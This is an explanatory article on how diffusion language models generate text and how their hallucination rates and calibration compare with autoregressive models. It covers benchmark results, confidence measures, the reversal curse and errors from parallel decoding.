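# Hallucination and calibration in diffusion language models compared with autoregressive ones

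## How does a diffusion language model write, and what do hallucination and calibration mean?

A diffusion language model learns to restore corrupted text. To write, it starts from a sequence of all blanks or all random words and turns it into text over several passes, working on many positions at once. Nearly all widely used language models are instead autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from left to right and never go back to change one.

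Companies and researchers adopted diffusion for text largely for speed. But the way a model writes might also affect how often it hallucinates, or produces fluent falsehoods, and whether its probabilities help identify them. A model's calibration is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy.

"Diffusion" covers more than one technique. The large open models of 2025 and 2026 corrupt the tokens themselves. An older approach adds numerical noise to vectors that represent words. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) describes a revival of this approach after some years of little activity.

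### Writing from left to right

An autoregressive model rests on an identity from probability theory. The probability of a text x with L tokens is a product of L simpler probabilities, one for each token given the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_L₋₁)

An autoregressive model takes in the text so far and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training gives it the true beginning of a text and penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token. This penalty is called cross-entropy. The model generates text by drawing a token from its predicted probabilities, appending it, and running again, so a text of 500 tokens takes 500 passes through the network.

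Since the formula is exact, the probability of a finished answer is the product of the probabilities the model gave each token, and feeding the answer back into the model produces the same probabilities again. The drawback is that each token becomes context for all later ones as soon as it appears, and the model cannot use later evidence to correct an early mistake. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the basic limits of the method.

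### Masked diffusion

Masked diffusion replaces the fixed order with a fill-in-the-blanks exercise. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, set it out for LLaDA, a model of 8 billion parameters. Take a text from the training data and draw a number t at random between 0 and 1. Then replace each token with a mask symbol with probability t, independently of the others. At t = 0.1 most of the text is still legible, and at t = 1 nothing is left of it. The network reads the damaged text, with context from both left and right, and returns a probability distribution for every masked position. Its training loss is

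loss = −E [ (1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃) ], with the sum running over masked positions i only

where x̃ is the damaged text, xᵢ is the token that stood at position i, and E is the average over training texts, values of t and random choices of mask. Positions that kept their token contribute nothing.

The factor 1/t gives each level of damage the same total weight on average. In a sentence of eight tokens, t = 0.25 masks two on average and each has a weight of 4, while t = 0.75 masks six and each has a weight of 4/3, so the total is eight either way. But an individual blank counts for more when the text is nearly intact, as Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dream 7B*. For their own model, they use a different weight, which is larger for a blank with plenty of visible text nearby.

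Nie and colleagues keep 1/t because it makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the text. Evaluators can't compute the exact value, so they use the bound, usually in the form of the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Older fill-in models such as BERT masked a fixed share of each text, whereas LLaDA is trained with t running all the way to 1, which prepares it to write from nothing.

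Generation then goes as follows.

1. Put a row of masks after the prompt. The length of the row is a setting.
2. Run the model once. For every masked position this gives a most likely token and its probability.
3. Keep the predictions with the highest probabilities and discard the others, so that those positions stay masked.
4. Run the model again on the partly filled text, and repeat until no masks are left.

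In theory, the choice in step 3 should be random, to mirror the random masking in training. Nie and colleagues instead keep the most confident predictions, which they found effective. The number of passes is also adjustable, and using fewer produces text faster but usually makes it worse.

Suppose someone asks where the Danube ends, and the loop writes an eight-token answer in four passes, two tokens per pass. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

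| Pass | Text after the pass | Tokens fixed, with their probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ | none |
| 1 | □ Danube □ □ □ □ □ . | "Danube" 0.93, full stop 0.97 |
| 2 | The Danube flows □ □ □ □ . | "The" 0.98, "flows" 0.81 |
| 3 | The Danube flows into the □ □ . | "into" 0.96, "the" 0.94 |
| 4 | The Danube flows into the Black Sea . | "Black" 0.95, "Sea" 0.97 |

The first pass also produced a prediction for the sixth position, perhaps "Black" at 0.35, but the loop discarded it. The loop commits a position only when it fixes the token there and that token becomes context for the rest. "Black" and "Sea" come from the same pass, so neither choice could depend on the other, which can produce mismatched pairs.

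The model gave "Danube" a probability of 0.93 when the rest of the answer was still blank. This is the token's commitment confidence, the probability the model gave it at the step that fixed it. Final-pass confidence is the probability the model gives the token when the finished sentence is fed through it once more. The two are the same for an autoregressive model but can differ a lot for a diffusion model, because the context has changed in between. A statement about "the model's confidence" therefore means little unless it is clear which one is meant.

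A basic masked diffusion model cannot change a token once it has filled it in. Under the rule that Nie and colleagues give, a position that has a token keeps it with probability 1, and Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* likewise states that later context cannot change a word that has replaced a mask. Yuan and colleagues list the correction of early mistakes among the strengths of diffusion in general, but that is wrong for the basic masked kind. Nie and colleagues do use the term "remasking", but for the discarding in step 3, which only affects predictions from the current pass. Remasking in the stronger sense turns a position that an earlier pass filled back into a mask, and the basic loop has no such operation.

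Masked diffusion is therefore closer to autoregression than it looks. Nie and colleagues note that their loss is equivalent to that of a model that predicts tokens one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If the loop fixes one token per pass, the model is autoregressive, but it can fill positions in any order and can't change a token once it is fixed. Masked diffusion differs more from autoregression when it fixes several tokens together, or when a variant allows revision.

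### Random tokens in place of masks, and text in blocks

Uniform-state diffusion corrupts a text by replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. The replacements aren't marked, so the model has to infer which tokens are noise, and the training loss covers every position. DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind, works this way, and *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how it generates text. Generation starts from 256 random tokens. On each pass, the model produces a probability distribution over tokens for every position, and the sampler computes each distribution's entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. The sampler accepts positions in order of increasing entropy until it has used up a small entropy budget, then fills the rest with new random tokens. The next pass evaluates every position again, including the accepted ones, so any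 of them can still change. The sampler stops once the average entropy falls below 0.005 and two consecutive passes give the same most likely text. It allows at most 48 passes and uses about 12 on average.

Block decoding brings back some of the left-to-right order. The model fills one block by diffusion, freezes it, and moves on to the next with the finished block as context. LLaDA can optionally run this way. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) treats block size as adjustable, from one token, which makes the model autoregressive, to the whole text, which makes it plain masked diffusion. It uses blocks of 32 tokens. Within a block, it accepts every prediction with a probability above 0.95, or a fixed number of the most probable ones if too few pass. DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256 tokens and can revise only the current block. According to Google's developer guide, the model commits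 each finished block to memory before it starts a new one. A false claim in the first paragraph of a long answer is then as permanent as it would be in an autoregressive model.

### The models

Most of the research uses a handful of models.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Starting point | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | February 2025 | 8 billion | none; 2.3 trillion tokens of training from scratch | masked |
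| Dream-7B | April 2025 | 7 billion | Qwen2.5-7B, then 580 billion more tokens | masked |
| LLaDA2.0 mini and flash | December 2025 | 16 and 100 billion | autoregressive Ling models | masked, in blocks |
| Mercury | 2025 | undisclosed | undisclosed | commercial, closed weights |
| DiffusionGemma | June 2026 | 25.2 billion, 3.8 billion active per token | Gemma 4 26B A4B | uniform-state, in blocks |

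Renmin University of China and Ant Group developed LLaDA, and the University of Hong Kong and Huawei developed Dream. Both models have successors. Ant Group followed LLaDA2.0 with a version that can edit tokens, described in *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026). *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduces iLLaDA, another 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, and acknowledges that the original LLaDA trailed strong autoregressive models such as Qwen2.5. Inception Labs offers its model, Mercury, only through a paid interface, which rules out most experiments that need internal probabilities.

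The starting point matters because a fair test of diffusion needs an autoregressive model that differs in as little else as possible. No public model is a close match for LLaDA-8B. It is usually compared with Meta's LLaMA3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens against LLaDA's 2.3 trillion, so a gap in factual knowledge between them could come from the data alone. Dream-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are a better pair because Dream started from Qwen's weights, though its extra training on other data could also cause differences. The two LLaDA2.0 models score close to the autoregressive models they were built from. Across 47 benchmarks, the small one averages 64.3 against 65.8, and the large one 73.2 against 72.2.

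DiffusionGemma allows the closest comparison, because the same weights can also write from left to right. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives scores of 73.2 for diffusion, 79.8 for the same weights in left-to-right mode, and 82.3 for the original Gemma 4. Most of the loss on that test therefore comes from the way the model decodes, and a smaller part comes from converting its weights. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic problems, the three scores are within half a point of one another. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), who announced the model in *DiffusionGemma*, call it experimental and recommend standard Gemma 4 to anyone who needs maximum quality.

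### Hallucination

A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported. Whether a sentence counts as one depends on what it is checked against, which is commonly either facts about the world or a source the user supplied.

Researchers often call agreement with the facts "factuality" and agreement with a source "faithfulness". If a travel brochure wrongly says that the Danube flows into the Baltic, a model that writes "the Black Sea" in its summary is factually correct but unfaithful to the brochure. Trivia benchmarks measure factuality, while summarisation benchmarks usually measure faithfulness, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. "Unsupported" describes a detail that the model adds and the source neither states nor rules out.

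The definition concerns the output, whatever its cause. If a diffusion model picks two words in the same pass and they form the name of a sea that does not exist, that is a hallucination, even though the decoding caused the error and the model would have named the right sea by choosing one word at a time. Text that breaks down into repeating one word is a different kind of failure, because nobody would mistake it for an answer.

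A model can also have low accuracy without hallucinating often. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, declines 10 and gets 30 wrong, its accuracy is 60% and its hallucination rate is 30%. A second model with the same accuracy that declined 35 and got 5 wrong would be far safer to rely on. Many benchmarks report only accuracy, so they are at best a rough guide to hallucination.

### Calibration and discrimination

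A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The confidence can come from the token probabilities, from a percentage the model writes when asked, or from how often repeated attempts agree. These can give very different numbers for the same answer. Token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is, so a model that splits its probability between "flows into" and "empties into" will look unsure even though it would state the same fact either way.

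An autoregressive model uses its probabilities to choose the next token. LLaDA and DiffusionGemma also use theirs, as a measure of confidence, to choose which positions to fill first, and DiffusionGemma uses them to decide when to stop. High confidence makes generation faster, so developers train for it. Bie and colleagues added a loss to LLaDA2.0 that sharpens the distribution on tokens the model already predicts correctly, and DiffusionGemma's second stage of training lowers entropy generally. But low entropy doesn't guarantee good text. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* notes that before the second stage, the model often fell into repetitive loops when run with its fast sampler. Its entropy collapsed, and the sampler stopped early as though the text were finished.

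The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort n answers into M groups (bins) by confidence, typically 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. In each bin B_m, take the gap between the share of right answers, acc(B_m), and the average confidence, conf(B_m). Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it, |B_m|:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|, with the sum running over bins m = 1 to M

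A score of zero is perfect. Researchers usually use a different measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), to assess how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

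Consider ten answers, five right and five wrong, from a model that gives 0.99 to each right one and 0.97 to each wrong one. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. All ten fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.98 and accuracy 0.5, so ECE is 0.48, which is dreadful. Now let the model give 0.5 to all ten. Confidence and accuracy agree exactly and ECE is 0. But the number carries no information about which answers to trust, and AUROC is 0.5. The two properties are independent in the sense that neither guarantees the other, and a study that reports only one has left half the question open. (ECE also depends on the bins. Put 0.99 and 0.97 in separate bins and the first figure becomes 0.49.)

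Temperature scaling, the standard fix for poor calibration, divides a network's raw scores for all the options by a single number T before the network turns them into probabilities. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. The T used is the one that best fits a separate set of questions with known answers. In the example, we can treat each confidence as a yes-or-no probability and divide its log-odds by 15, which is close to the best fit for those ten answers. This changes 0.99 to 0.58 and 0.97 to 0.56. ECE drops to about 0.07, and AUROC stays at 1 because the order of the confidences hasn't changed. The order can shift a little when the options are a whole vocabulary or the answers are several tokens long, but temperature scaling still serves to correct the size of the confidences. It does little for a model whose confidence fails to separate right answers from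 wrong ones.

Diffusion samplers also use a temperature, and DiffusionGemma's falls from 0.8 to 0.4 during generation. This temperature affects the entropies used to choose which positions to accept, so changing it changes the text. Recalibrating a finished answer therefore requires rescaling its recorded scores without changing the sampler's temperature.

Much of the practical value of confidence comes from selective answering, in which a system answers only if its confidence clears a threshold and otherwise declines or passes the question to a person. In the first version of the example, a threshold of 0.98 accepts the five right answers and rejects the five wrong ones. In the second version, every threshold accepts all ten or none. Selective answering thus depends on ranking, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and bad calibration can lead them to choose a poor one. A user who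 took the first model's numbers at face value and required 90% confidence would accept all ten answers, half of them false.

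## Do diffusion models state more falsehoods than comparable autoregressive models?

Before anyone had measured this, there were plausible arguments both ways, which *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) sets out. Autoregressive models have two well-known weaknesses that come from writing in one direction. They tend to build on their early mistakes (the "snowballing effect"), and they often can't produce a fact in the reverse of the order they learned it (the "reversal curse"). Diffusion models might avoid both because they look at the whole text while writing. But they also start from noise, which might make them less factual, since randomness in decoding was already known to make autoregressive models less factual.

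In Guo and Tan's comparison, the diffusion models did worse on almost every measure. This is good evidence about the models they tested, but much weaker evidence about diffusion as a method of generating text.

### The matched pairs

Guo and Tan compared LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, which has a similar architecture and size, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was initialized from. All four were base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions or decline questions. Each diffusion model used one denoising step per token and a temperature of zero, without dividing the output into blocks. LLaDA first filled the positions where its top prediction was most probable, while Dream started with those where its predictions had the lowest entropy.

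The tests came from HalluLens, a benchmark that checks answers against facts about the world.

- PreciseWikiQA asks short questions about details in Wikipedia articles, some on central topics and some on obscure ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 5,000 questions and sorted each response into correct, incorrect or refusal.
- LongWiki asks for answers of up to 1,024 tokens to 250 open-ended prompts. Gemini split each answer into separate claims and checked them against passages from the relevant Wikipedia article.
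- NonExistentRefusal asks the model to describe 2,000 things that don't exist, with names recombined from real species and medicines. The right response is to say that there is no such thing.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions: refused | 28.72% | 21.40% | 18.12% | 26.96% |
| Short questions: hallucination rate | 85.94% | 95.13% | 89.06% | 92.54% |
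| Short questions: correct | 10.30% | 3.92% | 9.06% | 6.04% |
| Long answers: precision | 0.408 | 0.271 | 0.376 | 0.345 |
| Long answers: recall | 0.293 | 0.306 | 0.441 | 0.400 |
| Long answers: F1 | 0.306 | 0.272 | 0.387 | 0.340 |
| Invented things accepted as real | 73.35% | 87.10% | 94.05% | 98.50% |

The hallucination rate here leaves out refusals. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model tried to answer, so it is tied to the correct rate:

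correct rate ≈ (1 − refusal rate) × (1 − hallucination rate)

For LLaDA, this gives 0.786 × 0.0487, or 3.8%, compared with the reported 3.92%. The fit is worst for Dream, with 5.4% calculated and 6.04% reported. Given a model's refusal rate, either its hallucination rate or its correct rate roughly determines the other, so the two aren't separate findings against diffusion.

Whether Dream states more falsehoods than Qwen depends on the denominator. Dream's false answers make up a larger share of the answers it attempted, but a smaller share of all questions asked (67%, compared with 73% for Qwen). Dream answered fewer questions correctly than Qwen, but it also stated fewer falsehoods because it declined more often. LLaDA does worse than LLaMA on both measures, with false answers to 75% of all questions compared with LLaMA's 61%.

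For long answers, precision is the share of claims that the article supports. Recall compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32, which stops a model from scoring well by writing one safe sentence, and F1 combines the two. LLaDA has much lower precision than LLaMA but slightly higher recall, which suggests that it made more claims overall, with a few more supported ones and a lot more unsupported ones. (A true claim that the article happens not to mention also counts as unsupported, so these scores understate the accuracy of all four models.)

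To check Gemini's verdicts, three annotators labelled a sample from each task. They agreed with Gemini on 88% of the short answers, 84% of the claims in long answers and 91% of the responses about invented things. That agreement is high enough to trust the large gap between LLaDA and LLaMA. The gap in precision between Dream and Qwen is only 0.031, which is hard to be sure of when Gemini and the annotators disagree on about one claim in six.

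These results barely test either of the early arguments. LLaDA and Dream can't change a token once they have filled it in, so seeing the rest of the text can help them plan but not correct errors. Guo and Tan attribute part of the gap to this, since an early error stays in place and affects the rest. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks its most probable token, so random sampling can't be the cause of the gap.

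### Broken text

"Hallucination" usually means a fluent falsehood, but some of the bad outputs failed in other ways. Guo and Tan describe three such failures in the diffusion models' text, and had people label 200 outputs, with more than one label allowed per output.

| Failure | What happens | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | The text stops abruptly or breaks off at a stray separator | 18% | 13% |
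| Incomplete denoising | Gaps, repeated fragments or empty symbols remain in the text | 60% | 44% |
| Context intrusion | The text swerves into an unrelated subject, often mathematics or code | 38% | 58% |

In one case of premature termination, the model was asked about an invented medicine, offered to help, and then stopped. An example of incomplete denoising was an answer about the U-107 class of boats, which included the words "had a crew of" but never gave a number. In a case of context intrusion, the model was asked who wrote the dialogue *Hortensius*. It began with an ordinary hallucination, naming the playwright Terence instead of Cicero, and then started adding up enormous numbers.

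Only the *Hortensius* answer would mislead anyone, so it matters how much of LLaDA's 95% is broken text. The percentages above don't show this, because Guo and Tan describe the 200 outputs as hallucinated in one place and as broken in another. If the annotators saw only broken outputs, the percentages show the mix of failures among those outputs but not how common broken text is.

The proposed explanation is that the model sometimes commits to a bad token far ahead and then has to make the rest of the text fit it. A stray number near the end of the sequence could pull the answer towards arithmetic. This fits Dream, which fills distant positions early and has more context intrusion. It fits LLaDA less well. Guo and Tan report that LLaDA writes almost from left to right, yet it has more incomplete denoising, which they attribute to nonsensical tokens placed later in the sequence. They also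 labelled no autoregressive outputs. Base models of any kind tend to continue into unrelated material after they have answered, so some of the context intrusion may have little to do with diffusion.

### More steps help Dream but not LLaDA

LLaDA and Dream can't revise tokens they have already chosen, so with more steps they only choose fewer tokens at once. Guo and Tan ran the long-answer task with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 steps to generate 1,024 tokens, an average of eight, four, two and one tokens per step. LLaDA's F1 stayed at about 0.27 at every setting, while Dream's rose each time the number of steps doubled.

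They attribute the difference to the order in which the models write. After 16 of 1,024 steps on a question about the Teton Range, LLaDA had written the start of a sentence, mostly in order. Dream had also started a sentence, but it had placed the word "Park" further along, with blanks in between. A model that writes out of order can gain more from choosing tokens one by one. Writing this way can also cause its own errors, and by step 256 Dream had written the same phrase about valleys and canyons twice.

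LLaDA's F1 didn't change when it went from choosing eight tokens per step to one. If choosing several tokens at once had caused its false claims, F1 should have risen. Dream's F1 did rise, but F1 also rises when a model makes more supported claims, so the number of false ones may have fallen less than the score suggests. Even with 1,024 steps, Dream reached only 0.340, against 0.387 for Qwen, so something else must account for the rest of the gap.

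### Is diffusion the cause?

Training data could explain most of LLaDA's deficit. LLaMA-3 was trained on far more text, which would especially help with questions about obscure details in Wikipedia. The models' similar scores on general benchmarks, which Guo and Tan cite to justify comparing them, don't rule this out, because a model can be good at arithmetic and grammar without having learned many facts.

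Diffusion models may also need more training to learn the same amount. Earlier work estimated that they need 16 times as much computing power. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) questions whether the shortage was of computing power or of data. In its experiments with limited data, autoregressive models led at first but soon stopped improving, and diffusion models overtook them given enough computation. Diffusion models could train on the same data up to 100 times and benefit almost as much as from new text, compared with about four times for autoregressive models. These experiments concern learning efficiency in general, and factual accuracy might not follow the same pattern, but they make it risky to assume that LLaDA's deficit is permanent.

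Guo and Tan argue that any difference between Dream and Qwen comes mainly from how they generate text, since Dream inherited Qwen's knowledge. That's too strong, because Dream's further training could have overwritten some of that knowledge. Guo and Tan acknowledge in their limitations that even light retraining shifts what a model knows. The missing control is a copy of Qwen given ordinary left-to-right training on the same extra text. If its hallucination rate also rose to 92%, the extra training would be the cause.

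The test conditions also put the diffusion models at a disadvantage. Guo and Tan note that neither model was explicitly trained to fill a single block as long as 1,024 tokens, so the results may not match what users see in practice, where many deployments use shorter blocks. The short questions may have a milder version of this problem, because their limit was 256 tokens and most answers need fewer than ten.

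No base model answered more than about one in ten short questions correctly. With 5,000 questions, a three-point gap is still well beyond chance. But the test mostly measures what models do when they don't know the answer, and a model that hasn't been trained to admit ignorance will usually make something up. The gap might be larger or smaller on questions that the models could answer half the time.

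### Models trained to follow instructions

Guo and Tan also tested models further trained as assistants, which are the kind people mostly use, but excluded them from the main analysis because their refusals were erratic. They added two diffusion models that generate text in blocks. Fast-dLLM v2 started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and LLaDA2.0-mini started from the autoregressive Ling-mini-2.0.

| Model | Type | Hallucination rate | Correct | Claims per long answer (median) | Invented things accepted |
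|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | autoregressive | 81.15% | 16.80% | 48 | 96.30% |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | diffusion | 94.80% | 4.66% | 10 | 87.10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | autoregressive | 86.92% | 10.62% | 54 | 79.55% |
| Dream-7B-Instruct | diffusion | 93.06% | 6.78% | 2 | 47.95% |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | diffusion, in blocks | 91.19% | 8.60% | 43 | 78.60% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | autoregressive | 90.58% | 8.96% | 72 | 80.20% |
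| LLaDA2.0-mini | diffusion, in blocks | 89.89% | 9.52% | 43 | 39.25% |

On questions about invented things, every diffusion model now does better than its autoregressive partner, the reverse of the result for base models. This is weak evidence of what the models know. Dream often declined because the question concerned medicine, with a stock reply that it can't give information on medications, and it would presumably have given the same reply about a real drug such as aspirin. LLaDA2.0-mini did say that the medicines don't exist, but often in the same words, with 564 of its 1,215 refusals containing the phrase "As of now, there is no". Guo and Tan leave open whether the model is better at recognising what it doesn't know or just picked up a habit of refusing.

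Dream's long answers had a precision of 0.950, by far the highest of any model, but that score is misleading on its own because Dream refused or returned nothing for nearly all of the 250 prompts. Its answers contained only 23 claims in total, compared with 13,281 in Qwen's.

On the short questions, LLaDA, Dream and Fast-dLLM v2 all hallucinate more than their partners, a clearer pattern than Guo and Tan's description of the results as "mixed" implies. This time Dream also does worse when false answers are counted per question, because its instruction-tuned version refuses less than Qwen does. It gives false answers to 82% of questions, against Qwen's 71%. LLaDA2.0-mini, the largest of the four diffusion models, hallucinates slightly less than Ling-mini-2.0, though the difference could easily be chance. One pair can't establish a trend, but it does show that a model converted to diffusion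 needn't hallucinate more on trivia than the model it came from.

### DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4

DiffusionGemma's weights can also generate text from left to right, so comparing its two modes can separate the effect of the generation method from that of retraining, both of which are possible causes in Dream's case.

The published results for DiffusionGemma do not include a test of hallucination. The main results in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cover 20 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge, images, instruction-following and tool use. NVIDIA's developer reference page, *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026), compares the model with Gemma 4 on 15 measures. It warns that the model may state things that are incorrect or out of date, but none of the 15 tests how often this happens. The published gaps between the models therefore reflect differences in capability.

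Some of the tests depend more on knowledge than others. MMLU-Pro and MMMLU are multiple-choice exams across many subjects, the second in many languages. AIME is a mathematics competition, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the score with the model's written reasoning on, then off.

| Test | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | Same weights, left to right | Gemma 4 |
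|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 77.6 / 77.9 | 78.8 / 79.1 | 82.6 / 82.6 |
| MMMLU | 81.5 / 76.3 | 82.2 / 78.0 | 86.3 / 78.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 69.1 / 50.8 | 84.2 / 57.5 | 88.3 / 80.0 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 47.6 / 40.0 | 59.1 / 42.2 | 64.8 / 56.2 |

Writing by diffusion lowers scores on the two exams by 0.7 to 1.7 points. Retraining lowers them by around four points, except on MMMLU without reasoning, where it doesn't lower them. On the mathematics and reasoning tests with reasoning on, however, diffusion itself accounts for most of the loss. If hallucination depends mainly on recall of facts, the exam results suggest that changes in the weights matter more than the order of writing. That would fit the suspicion about Dream's further training. The evidence is indirect, though, because a multiple-choice exam includes the right answer among the options and doesn't reward a model for declining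 to answer.

Google's team attributes the deficit to short retraining, a final stage aimed at speed, and the model's learned tendency to write short answers, none of which is inherent to diffusion. With reasoning on, the model wrote about 4,000 tokens per answer across seven benchmarks, against 7,200 for Gemma 4, and according to the team it loses some of the benefit of longer reasoning as a result.

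NVIDIA's page has one result in DiffusionGemma's favour. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, DiffusionGemma scored 11.0% without tools and Gemma 4 scored 8.7%. When the models could search, DiffusionGemma scored 11.9% and Gemma 4 scored 17.2%.

That comparison bears on faithfulness to sources, which Guo and Tan didn't test because base models are bad at following the instructions for tasks such as summarisation. DiffusionGemma did worse than Gemma 4 on the nearest substitutes on NVIDIA's page. Its average error was 0.319 against 0.149 on OmniDocBench, which tests how accurately a model can turn a page image into text, and it scored 32.0% against 44.1% on a test of retrieving particular items from a very long conversation. A model that misreads its source or can't find the right passage is likely to misreport it. But omissions and formatting slips also lower these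 scores, and neither is a hallucination. Whether diffusion models invent more when summarising a document is still an open question.

One worked example also supports the early optimism. The prompt gives an arithmetic problem and asks for the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 opened with −1, worked through the steps, got −25 and corrected itself. DiffusionGemma also started with −1 as its leading guess, but it could still change the opening while generating the reasoning below it, and its finished text opened with −25. Google's team chose the example to illustrate the point, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

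### The reversal curse

Diffusion models have their clearest advantage on facts that appear in only one order in the training data. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, trained five models on facts stated in one direction, such as the child of a given parent, and then tested them in the other, such as the parent of a given child. The table shows how often each model got the reversed question exactly right. T-REx is a collection of facts about many kinds of entity.

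| Training facts | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | 48.3% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Child to parent | 43.7% | 54.0% | 6.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| T-REx | 81.5% | 35.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

The diffusion models were right 62% to 92% of the time when asked for facts in the direction they were trained on, compared with 89% to 100% for the two Qwen models. The diffusion models were somewhat worse at recalling facts as taught but far better at recalling them in reverse. Qwen3.5 is a newer model built for reasoning, but that didn't help it.

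The usual explanation is that masked training works in both directions. Given "Alice's child is Bob", an autoregressive model practises predicting Bob from Alice but never Alice from Bob. A masked model sometimes sees "□'s child is Bob" and has to predict Alice. Jeon and colleagues point out that this explanation is incomplete, because the blank is to the left of Bob in the training sentence but to the right in "Bob's parent is □". Practice with one arrangement doesn't necessarily help with the other.

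They work out an answer for a network with a single layer. The score that the network gives to token A at a masked position i is

score(A) = Σ αᵢₖ · Y(A, xₖ), with the sum running over all positions k

where xₖ is the token at position k. The weight αᵢₖ is how much attention position i pays to position k, and Y(A, B) is a stored number for how strongly the presence of B favours A. Most current language models encode position in a way that affects α but leaves Y alone. Training on "□'s child is Bob" raises Y(Alice, Bob), and "Bob's parent is □" uses the same number, so it benefits as long as the blank still pays attention to Bob. Jeon and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions the raw attention scores in the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together. Left-to-right training on the same sentence raises Y(Bob, Alice) instead, which is no use for the reversed question.

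Small experiments support this. One-layer masked models that saw pairs in only one order answered 34% to 56% of reversed questions correctly, depending on sequence length, while one-layer autoregressive models answered none correctly. The researchers then changed only how the masked model encodes position. For sequences of ten tokens, reversed accuracy was 11.5% with an older method that mixes position into the stored information, 43.1% with the method used in LLaDA and Dream, and 99.8% with one that adds a penalty for distance. The advantage thus depends on both masked training and particular architectural choices, and Jeon and colleagues say that calling the models "diffusion" doesn't explain it.

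Seeing text in both directions also only partly solves the problem. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B". The model answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time but "Who is B's child?" only 47% of the time, close to what Jeon and colleagues found. Accuracy was 25% for "Whose parent is B?", which means nearly the same as "Who is B's child?", and also for "Whose child is A?", which doesn't reverse the fact. Unfamiliar wording alone can therefore lower accuracy as much as reversal. With facts about companies and their chief executives, accuracy fell from 84% to below 1% when the question was reversed. He and colleagues tested no autoregressive model, so their results don't contradict the advantage that Jeon and colleagues report.

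It is unclear how much this reduces hallucination in ordinary use. Well-known facts appear in training data in both orders, so the benefit should be largest for obscure facts that appear in only one. Guo and Tan's short questions included many obscure facts, and LLaDA and Dream still got fewer of them right than their autoregressive counterparts did.

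## What errors come from choosing several words at once?

Guo and Tan's main comparison gave each diffusion model one pass per token, which is slower than most people would run it. People usually choose diffusion because one pass can fill several positions. DiffusionGemma averages roughly 21 tokens per pass. Filling several positions at once can make even a perfectly trained model produce false statements that it would have avoided by filling one at a time.

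These errors occur because one pass returns a separate list of probabilities for each blank. It doesn't return probabilities for combinations of words, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion possible pairs. A sampler that fills two blanks from the same pass therefore draws each word without regard to the other. *Fast-dLLM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "curse of parallel decoding" and borrows an example about two-word poker hands. "High card" and "full house" are both real hands, but separate draws can combine them into "high house".

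### A worked example

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "One Nobel laureate in physics was born in [year] in [city]". It has learned only two cases, which it treats as equally likely: 1879 with Ulm (Albert Einstein) and 1867 with Warsaw (Marie Curie). Each year and each city is a single token. The model correctly assigns each year a probability of exactly 50% in the first blank, and each city exactly 50% in the second.

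| Completed sentence | Correct probability | Both blanks in one pass | One blank per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1879, Ulm | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1867, Warsaw | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1879, Warsaw | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 1867, Ulm | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Half the sentences from a single pass are false, and they are as fluent as the true ones. If the sampler fills in the year first and then runs the model again, the model takes the year into account when it predicts the city. Once the sampler has chosen "1879", the model gives Ulm a probability of 100%, so none of the sentences are false. Filling in the city first works equally well.

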